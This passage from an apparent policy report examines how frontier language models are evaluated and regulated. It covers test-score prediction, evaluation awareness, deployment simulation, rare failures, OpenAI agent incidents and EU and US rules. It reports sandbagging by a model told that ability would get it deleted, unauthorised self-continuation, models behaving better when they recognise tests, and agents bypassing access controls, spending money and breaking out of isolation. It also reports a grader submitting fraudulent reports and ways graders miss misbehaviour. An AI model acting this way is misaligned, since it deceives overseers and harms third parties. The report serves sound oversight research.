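There is good evidence that a model's score on one capability test helps predict its scores on others. A score that didn't would be a poor guide to the model's work for customers. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. One number tracks general capability, and scores on 131 of the 133 benchmarks rise with it. The other distinguishes models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those relatively better at competition mathematics and web research.

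Their method converts each percentage score s into log(s / (100 − s)), so that a rise from 50 to 60 counts as much as one from 95 to about 96.6. It then predicts the converted score of model m on benchmark b as

average + a_m + d_b + u_m1·v_b1 + u_m2·v_b2.

Here a_m is how far the model's scores are above average, and d_b is how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms adjust for the kinds of benchmark that suit the model.

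When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the method predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Knowing the scores on five well-chosen benchmarks cut the error to 3.93 points, though they picked the five using the same scores they then predicted. They also tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data from older ones. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score per model, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

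The last figure understates the typical error because the calculation counts the known scores as perfect predictions. If ten of a model's 30 published scores are known, ten of the 30 errors are zero, so the median lies between the fifth and sixth smallest of the other 20. Still, different test software alone can shift a model's score by more than 5 points, so an error of 4 or 5 points is about as small as can be expected from public scores.

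The predicted scores also put 84 percent of model pairs in the right order, and 92 percent of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart.

These findings use test scores to predict other test scores, not performance in paid work. Scores on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance programming jobs, follow the general-capability number about as closely as those on any other benchmark, which is some reason to expect scores to carry over to that kind of work. But many office tasks have neither the clear description nor the fixed marking method of a benchmark job. Most of the scores in the collection come from tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and factual knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that a model can improve quickly in fields where success is easy to measure while remaining unreliable in tasks that need social judgement.

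A capability test also assumes that the model answers as well as it can. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of Beam, an open-weight model, told models that advanced knowledge would get them deleted. Beam then gave deliberately wrong answers often enough for the researchers to study the behavior, although a second model that read Beam's reasoning usually detected it. A low score is therefore a safe upper bound on a model's ability only if the model had no reason to underperform.

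### Does the model recognise the test?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. One way to measure it is to ask the model whether a transcript came from a test or from a real user. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2, using transcripts of its own work, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

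Another way is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and count explicit remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to do this. They also counted *metagaming*, their term for reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the work.

| Where GPT-5.2 was working | Judged to be a test, when asked | Remarks about being in a safety test | Metagaming |
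|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly breaking rules) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating for a higher score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 recognised practically every one. It could recognise them by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It mistook a few real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

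This could badly mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it distinguishes tests from real conversations as accurately as GPT-5.2 did, it will misbehave in at most 0.02 percent of test runs and about 1.9 percent of real conversations. The table does not show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but a conventional test could not rule it out.

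A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a much less sensitive measure of whether it recognises a test than its answers to direct questions. GPT-5.2 recognised every reward-hacking test when asked, but commented on being in a test in only 1.2 percent of them. Asking may itself prompt the model to consider whether it is in a test, so the share of runs in which it had noticed on its own probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between these figures.

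Researchers can also record the numbers a language model computes while it reads known tests and known real conversations, then search for a pattern that distinguishes the two. The pattern may show that the model recognizes tests even when it doesn't say so. It may also reflect only the difference in format between exam questions and chat, which the model could register without concluding that it is being tested. To find out, researchers can suppress the pattern and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, it probably behaved better before because it recognized the test, unless suppressing the pattern affected its behavior in some other way.

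Evaluation awareness can grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the measured rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent between an early and a late checkpoint of one large training run. Some training intended to make models safer at least doubled the rate.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) cite work on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which awareness of being tested influenced how the models behaved in safety tests. The size of the effect is harder to establish, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model comments on the test in 27 percent of runs, and misbehaves in 1 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehavior is 3.9 percent, which an evaluator might correct to 5 percent by counting only the runs without a comment. But if the model also noticed the test in many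 of those runs, 5 percent would still underestimate how often it misbehaves when it is unaware of being tested.

Reflection made a comparison of this kind for Beam and found that, except in jailbreak tests, Beam commented on being tested about as often as it did on prompts meant to represent deployment. Those prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, rather than from Beam's own users, so the result shows only that most of Reflection's tests prompt no more of these comments than old chats do. Beam commented more often in the jailbreak tests partly because it pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may be desirable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a lack of comments is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. GPT-5.2 made almost no such comments in the reward-hacking tests, which supports that warning.

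### Rates from staged scenarios

Most propensity tests set up a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. For example, Reflection ran Beam through 16 scenarios, 20 times each. Each scenario gave Beam a routine task and a chance to weaken some control over itself, though nothing forced it to. A frontier model simulated the environment and graded the results. Reflection discarded the runs in which Beam seemed to recognise the test, but this would miss any runs in which Beam recognised the test without showing it.

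Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight. It did try to keep itself running without permission in about 30 percent of the runs that tested for this, but all of those runs came from one of three scenarios. If each scenario contributed about the same number of runs, Beam did it about 90 percent of the time in that one. If the testers had written nine scenarios that Beam passed instead of two, the overall rate would have been about 9 percent. A percentage like this depends too heavily on the choice of scenarios to show how often a model would do the same thing in use.

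Several models that Reflection used for comparison scored zero in one of these scenarios because they failed to notice that a shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered copying themselves elsewhere. A more capable successor with the same tendencies might notice and score much worse. A good result on propensity can therefore come from low capability rather than restraint.

Models also misbehave when nobody tries to tempt them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), models competed in a simulated market, and 12.6 percent of the 2,583 emails they sent one another were misaligned, most often because they contained false factual claims. The study compares this rate with results from tests designed to provoke covert rule-breaking, in which o4-mini misbehaved 8.7 percent of the time and o3 13 percent. The rates may well be similar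 by coincidence, because the two kinds of study covered different models and counted different things. The market was also a simulation, though less contrived than most propensity tests.

With the testing company Andon Labs, Reflection has gone further and given Beam a real vending business to run in the cafeteria of its New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and arranges deliveries, while people approve its bank transfers and limit its spending. Because these controls would block some misconduct, the testers count what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves. This is what biometric testers call an operational evaluation, and it has the same drawback of covering only one system in one building.

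### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations rather than invented scenarios, in a method they call *deployment simulation*. They take a ChatGPT conversation up to one of the user's messages, discard the old model's answer, and have the new model write its own. Automated graders check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad answers is their forecast for the released model. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

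OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

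| Kind of content | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

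OpenAI's more traditional test uses prompts that have provoked bad answers before. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in use, as expected with hard prompts, but the test can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5 failed on 11.7 percent of the difficult prompts about hate and GPT-5.4 on 5.7 percent, but in use GPT-5.4 produced hateful content more than three times as often as GPT-5 had. Users may have been asking for different things by then, which a fixed set of prompts can't reflect.

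In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and deployment simulation did so in 12. In three of the six cases the difficult prompts missed, neither model gave any bad answers in the test, so there was no prediction.

The simulation was less good at predicting the size of an increase. The rate rose in eight of the 13 cases, and the forecast was too low in all eight, by factors of about 1.5 to 3.5. Some underestimation is expected, because selecting the largest increases also selects the cases that a forecast is likely to have underestimated. Even so, a developer that sees a large increase in the simulation should probably prepare for a larger one.

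Williams and colleagues used a simulation of GPT-5.4 to forecast how often it would misbehave. On the measure of overall accuracy they had chosen in advance, the simulation did no better than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, but nobody knows before a release which kinds those will be. The researchers had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at its real rates.

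Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that if the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can presumably fix many of these differences by engineering.

A harder problem is that the rate of misbehaviour in use is unstable. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks in which ChatGPT used one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. A forecast made before release can't account for adjustments the developer makes later.

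### What outsiders can do with the method

Outside evaluators cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 public ones from WildChat. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the method used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

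Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which makes deception harder to detect. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned actions such as deception rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this may be due to chance. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly estimate how common a kind of misbehaviour will be, but would be much less reliable at picking the better of two models.

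The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it can miss problems that build up over a long conversation. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. However, CSIS cites Anthropic work in which models became more harmful after repeated prompts on emotionally sensitive subjects.

Developers already measure their products in use, but these measurements may not replace deployment simulation. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, completed tasks and returning customers show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not, for example, whether it helps users check an answer. When OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, users in the trial liked it even though it was sycophantic. Deployment simulation at least counts specific kinds of misbehaviour, whether or not users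 object to them.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of answers, the chance that n independent tests will reveal it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, by the same calculation that gives the earlier 3/n rule. The table shows this chance for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

| Number of answers | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
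|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, but a company whose model gives a million answers should expect it ten times. This can happen even when the model and settings are the same and the tests are perfectly realistic.

A larger test can detect rarer failures, but some will still be too rare for it to detect reliably. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and if each had sent just one message a week, that failure would have occurred about 50 times a week.

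Auditors also have to notice a failure when it appears in the sample. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. To be confident of ten appearances, they need to expect 20, which is a rate of one in 35,000 answers. Their finding that GPT-5.4 showed no new kind of misbehaviour therefore applies only to misbehaviour at least that common. They could have missed a kind that occurs once in 50,000 answers, which would still occur 20 times in every million.

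Rare failures are more likely to occur in long tasks. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a web browser. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a 500-step task has about a 0.5 percent chance of including a harmful step. This assumes that the chance is the same at every step, but in practice a model that is stuck may take greater risks.

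Difficult prompts are poor at predicting failure rates, but they help testers find rare failures. If a tester finds prompts that make the failure 100 times as likely, 1,000 tests will have a 63 percent chance of revealing it instead of 1 percent. The tester then knows that the failure exists but not how common it is, unless somebody can estimate how much the prompts increased its likelihood. Some failures will still appear only after release. OpenAI looks for these by having models examine users' reactions for signs that an answer went wrong, including errors the users did not notice.

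### OpenAI's agent incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Among other things, agents bypassed access controls, spent money without permission, and changed live systems. Most of the cases date from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

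These incidents are hard to use as evidence of how testing differs from use, because several happened during training or testing. In the most serious case, in July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, running with fewer safeguards than its products have. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often a released model would do such a thing, but it shows that a test can cause real harm when the computers it runs on can reach outside systems.

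Before the July incident, testing had revealed the kind of behaviour involved, but OpenAI did not foresee how far it would go. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* records that OpenAI said publicly it had already seen and reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. In late May, an internal team had also observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.

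This is partly because most of the agents involved put an enormous amount of reasoning into tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An average over ordinary tasks would have given little idea of what they might do. Evaluators can now test for this situation deliberately. The AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-6 Astra, with internet access apparently left on by accident, came close to it.

The 19 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI hasn't said how many agent tasks they came from and it finds more cases as its monitoring improves. The number of published cases also understates how many people were affected. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

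Two of the cases raise doubts about automated graders. In one, a grader did not consistently flag an agent's unauthorised access to data and marked some of the resulting answers correct. In the other, a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. Deployment simulation relies on automated graders before and after release. If a grader overlooks some kind of misbehaviour both times, the forecast will match the measured rate even though both are too low.

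OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This makes testing safer but less like use, because customers' agents do go online. Williams and colleagues partly solve this by having another model imitate the responses of websites and other tools. They tried it on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and asked a model to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the imitating model had little information, its simulations passed as real only 11.6 percent of the time. When it could consult the original session, the code and a record of past tool responses, and could read from live network services, they passed 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge were guessing.

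## What do the rules for frontier models require, and what is missing?

Several governments now have rules for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside test before release. California requires developers to publish safety reports but doesn't require them to let outsiders test their models, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The US and UK governments test some models themselves, but only if the developers agree.

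### The European Union's code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. Developers can comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They may also comply in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the Code binds only companies that sign it. The Code's safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

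Under the Code, a developer tests its model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, and brings in outside evaluators to do the same. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer. They should get at least 20 business days for most tests, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

A developer may do without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exemption could apply often, because few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, according to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

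Outside tests are also not required if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model can score at most slightly higher on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This test is sensible for capabilities but weaker for tendencies, which can change while benchmark scores stay the same. For example, a developer that never tested for flattery would not have known that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the model more flattering.

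If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety argument, the Code requires it to repeat the full risk assessment before the change reaches customers. More training, new tools and longer reasoning time can all count. The developer must also update its report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Developers can misjudge this, as OpenAI did when it expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle.

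Under the Code, tests have to match the tools and software that the developer expects people to use with the model, and evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer describes the versions on the market to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, and provides the system prompt. The Code does not require developers to give customers an identifier to check against the model they are using.

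The AI Office receives the full report, including at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market. The developer can't punish them for publishing their findings and can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

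### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing than this does not have to report on it. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to change the definition of a covered model.

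When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved no third-party evaluators could comply by reporting that.

The same duty applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but each developer describes in its own safety policy how it decides what counts, so two developers could make the same change and only one would have to report it. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must generally describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

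SB 53 doesn't require developers to show that the deployed model is the one they assessed. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly published results for a safer version than the one it deployed might break the law. Someone would have to discover the difference before the law could be enforced, and that person would most likely be an employee.

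An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The delay would have given the small auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, not how their models behaved, but they might have caught a mismatch between tested and deployed versions. The enacted law does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

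New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended Act requires the same kind of transparency report as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Lawmakers dropped the third-party audit that was in their original bill (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

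New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps define "substantial modification", a term California leaves developers to define.

### Testing by the US and UK governments

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give its AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has apparently changed its name again, to CAISSI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

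Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, added tests of models' hacking abilities. A classified benchmark determines which models it covers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the order, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to selected partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a developer has to resubmit a model after changing it, or whether anyone compares the released version with the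 tested one.

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the White House wanted to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. The White House had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

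| Rules | Who tests | Which version | When a change requires a new test | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer and, with exemptions, outside evaluators | Strongest versions, with and without safeguards | Before release, if the change materially undermines the safety argument | Summary, where necessary |
| California SB 53 | Developer; outsiders optional | New or substantially modified models | When the developer's own criteria are met | Summaries, with redactions |
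| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, unless the state makes its own rules | As in California |
| US federal framework | Government | Unreleased models above a classified threshold | Unpublished | Framework unpublished as of September 2026 |
| UK institute | Government | Whatever developers provide | No public rule | Some findings |

### Reviews inside companies

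In the clearest recent case of a test stopping a release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

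In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. Reviewing a model before staff use it makes sense because several of OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. California's law covers internal use mainly through confidential summaries that large developers send to a state office, normally every three months.

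Internal reviewers can examine the exact model and settings that the company will deploy, which outside evaluators seldom can. But OpenAI sets the standard, runs the tests and judges the results. The GPT-6.1 case is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad result at a commercial cost. Outsiders still don't know how close its released models came to the standard.

### Fixed versions, secret tests and limited attempts

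The face recognition record supports several practices that could make outside tests of language models more informative. The easiest is to give each version a fixed identifier. British police had no easy way to tell which NIST score applied to their Cognitec software. For language models, the hosting service Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash. Keeping old versions available is harder because each one takes up computing capacity.

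An identifier only has to show that something changed, so a developer could update it immediately and explain the change later. Delaying the explanation would address an objection developers can raise, that identifiers harm security. When somebody finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer may have to change them within hours, and a public notice could tell attackers where to look.

Secret test material, such as NIST's photographs and ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles, keeps developers from training on the answers. Secrecy is harder to maintain with language models. NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers, with no connection to the developer, but an evaluator who uses a developer's API sends the developer every question. The EU Code forbids developers to store or analyse these questions without permission. An evaluator can't easily confirm that developers comply,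 so it has to keep paying for new questions.

Flaws in a secret test can also go unnoticed. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified US standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the standard be reviewed by federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers for money. NIST deals with the problem by publishing its methods and keeping only the test images secret, but the methods of a hacking test may be sensitive too.

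Limits on the number of attempts matter for safety tests as well as leaderboards. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it completes 300 independent test runs without a harmful action. A model that causes harm in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer submits ten equally harmful variants, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent (1 − 0.951^10).

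NIST's limit of one algorithm every four months would largely prevent this, but it would be too slow for models that change every few weeks. It could even do harm by delaying the retest of a model after its developer has fixed a dangerous fault. Evaluators could instead allow retests, count them, and require more runs per attempt for developers that want more attempts. With ten attempts, about 525 clean runs per attempt would bring the overall chance of a false pass back to 5 percent.

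### Publication, settings and follow-up

NIST's policy is to publish bad scores along with good ones, but none of the rules for frontier models requires this. Publishing every result would cost evaluators little money, but they might lose access to models. Developers can refuse most outside tests, as Amazon did when it kept Rekognition out of NIST's 2019 study.

Detailed results about weapons or hacking could also help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts and methods, but not the version tested, the date or the number of attempts.

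Evidence from both fields strongly supports testing at deployed settings. The threshold greatly changed the Cognitec software's error rates, and the confirmation policy did the same for most of OpenAI's models. The number of runs needed grows with the number of combinations of settings. Three levels of reasoning effort, two sets of tools and two system prompts make 12 configurations, and testing each 300 times takes 3,600 runs.

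Many customers write their own system prompts, so a model has no single deployed setting. Evaluators could test the default settings of the most popular products, along with a version without safeguards to estimate the worst case, but they would need to know those defaults. British police have refused to disclose their thresholds, and developers outside the EU could likewise refuse to disclose their system prompts.

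Checking systems in real use can reveal errors that earlier tests missed, as it did with NeoFace on the street and with GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. The street test needed hundreds of volunteers, plus staff to track them, while checking a chatbot in use requires access to private conversations.

Privacy is therefore the main objection. The EU Code gives outside evaluators access to released models but not to what people write to them. To address the privacy objection, the developer could run an outside evaluator's automated graders on its own traffic and share only the counts. The evaluator would have to trust the developer not to leave out unfavourable conversations, unless an auditor checked how the developer chose the sample.

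### When should a changed model be tested again?

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" are too vague for developers to know when to act. They propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, tools, routing or similar parts | Disclose it in a log within a fixed period |
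| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Capability | Benchmark scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or a dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |

Suppose a shopping assistant's system prompt tells it when to ask before buying something, and the developer deletes that instruction because customers find the questions annoying. If the assistant behaves like GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, its rate of harmful actions would rise from 8.0 to 18.8 percent.

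The component trigger applies immediately, whatever effect the new prompt has, and the developer logs the change. Under current rules, the developer might not have to tell anyone about it. The EU Code requires an updated report only if the developer has grounds to think its safety argument no longer holds, and California's law requires one only if the developer considers the new prompt a substantial modification.

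The developer then sends its fixed set of prompts to the assistant. If many of them involve purchases, the answers will contain far fewer questions to the user, and the drift trigger will probably apply. The trigger may not apply if most of the prompts are about history or poetry.

The capability trigger probably doesn't apply, because the model does no better on benchmarks, refuses the same requests as before and has gained no dangerous ability. The proposal would therefore not require a new evaluation, even though harmful actions have more than doubled. This is a serious gap, because a system prompt mostly changes a model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

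A simple fix would be to also require a new evaluation when any of the developer's published safety test results clearly changes. By the earlier formula for detecting changes, about 150 runs before and 150 after would be enough to detect this change.

Requiring developers to disclose system prompt changes afterwards seems better than requiring a regulator's approval first. Waiting for approval would have delayed OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt.

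Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist the proposal because fixed thresholds bring costs and audits. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes. They also concede that developers could tune a model to the fixed prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifts. Secret or rotating prompts would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal does not work well for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can change it.

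Many developers' terms of service could restrict outside testing, so the proposal includes legal protection for people who test models in good faith. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer. The ban on commercial purposes could exclude firms that are paid to test models. Testers should notify the developer after the test, because a developer that knew about the test in advance could send the tester's requests to a different version of the model.

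### Where the comparison with NIST fails

NIST tests whether a fixed program can tell if two photographs show the same person. The correct answers are known, and NIST can run the same program again years later. Evaluators of language models often access the model over the internet, where the developer can change it during the test. Many of their questions, such as whether a model deceives people, have no answer key, so the result depends on the scenarios used and on who grades the answers.

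The result also depends on the evaluator's skill. A language model may fail a hacking task with one set of tools and succeed with another, whereas NIST gives every face recognition algorithm its photographs through the same interface. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors design their studies differently because there are no technical standards. A language model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and face recognition software is not known to have this problem.

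Public chatbots are easier to test after release than a police force's face search, which nobody outside the police can query. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot on the day of its release and again a month later. Evaluators can therefore make up for some of the uncertainty about a submitted version by testing the released one.

Copying NIST's tests would not create a chain of custody for language models, because those tests don't establish that customers run the tested version. Creating one would probably require someone to inspect the developer's own systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow an approach from accounting, in which outsiders examine how an organisation builds and runs a system as well as what the system produces. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating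 housing, both far simpler than a frontier developer's operations.

An inspector could follow one of a frontier developer's models from its final safety test to the servers that customers use, comparing hashes of the files at each step and recording the system prompt and filters. The public would need to see only whether the tested and deployed versions matched. But the inspector would need access to some of the company's most closely guarded computers, and would have to return whenever the model changed.
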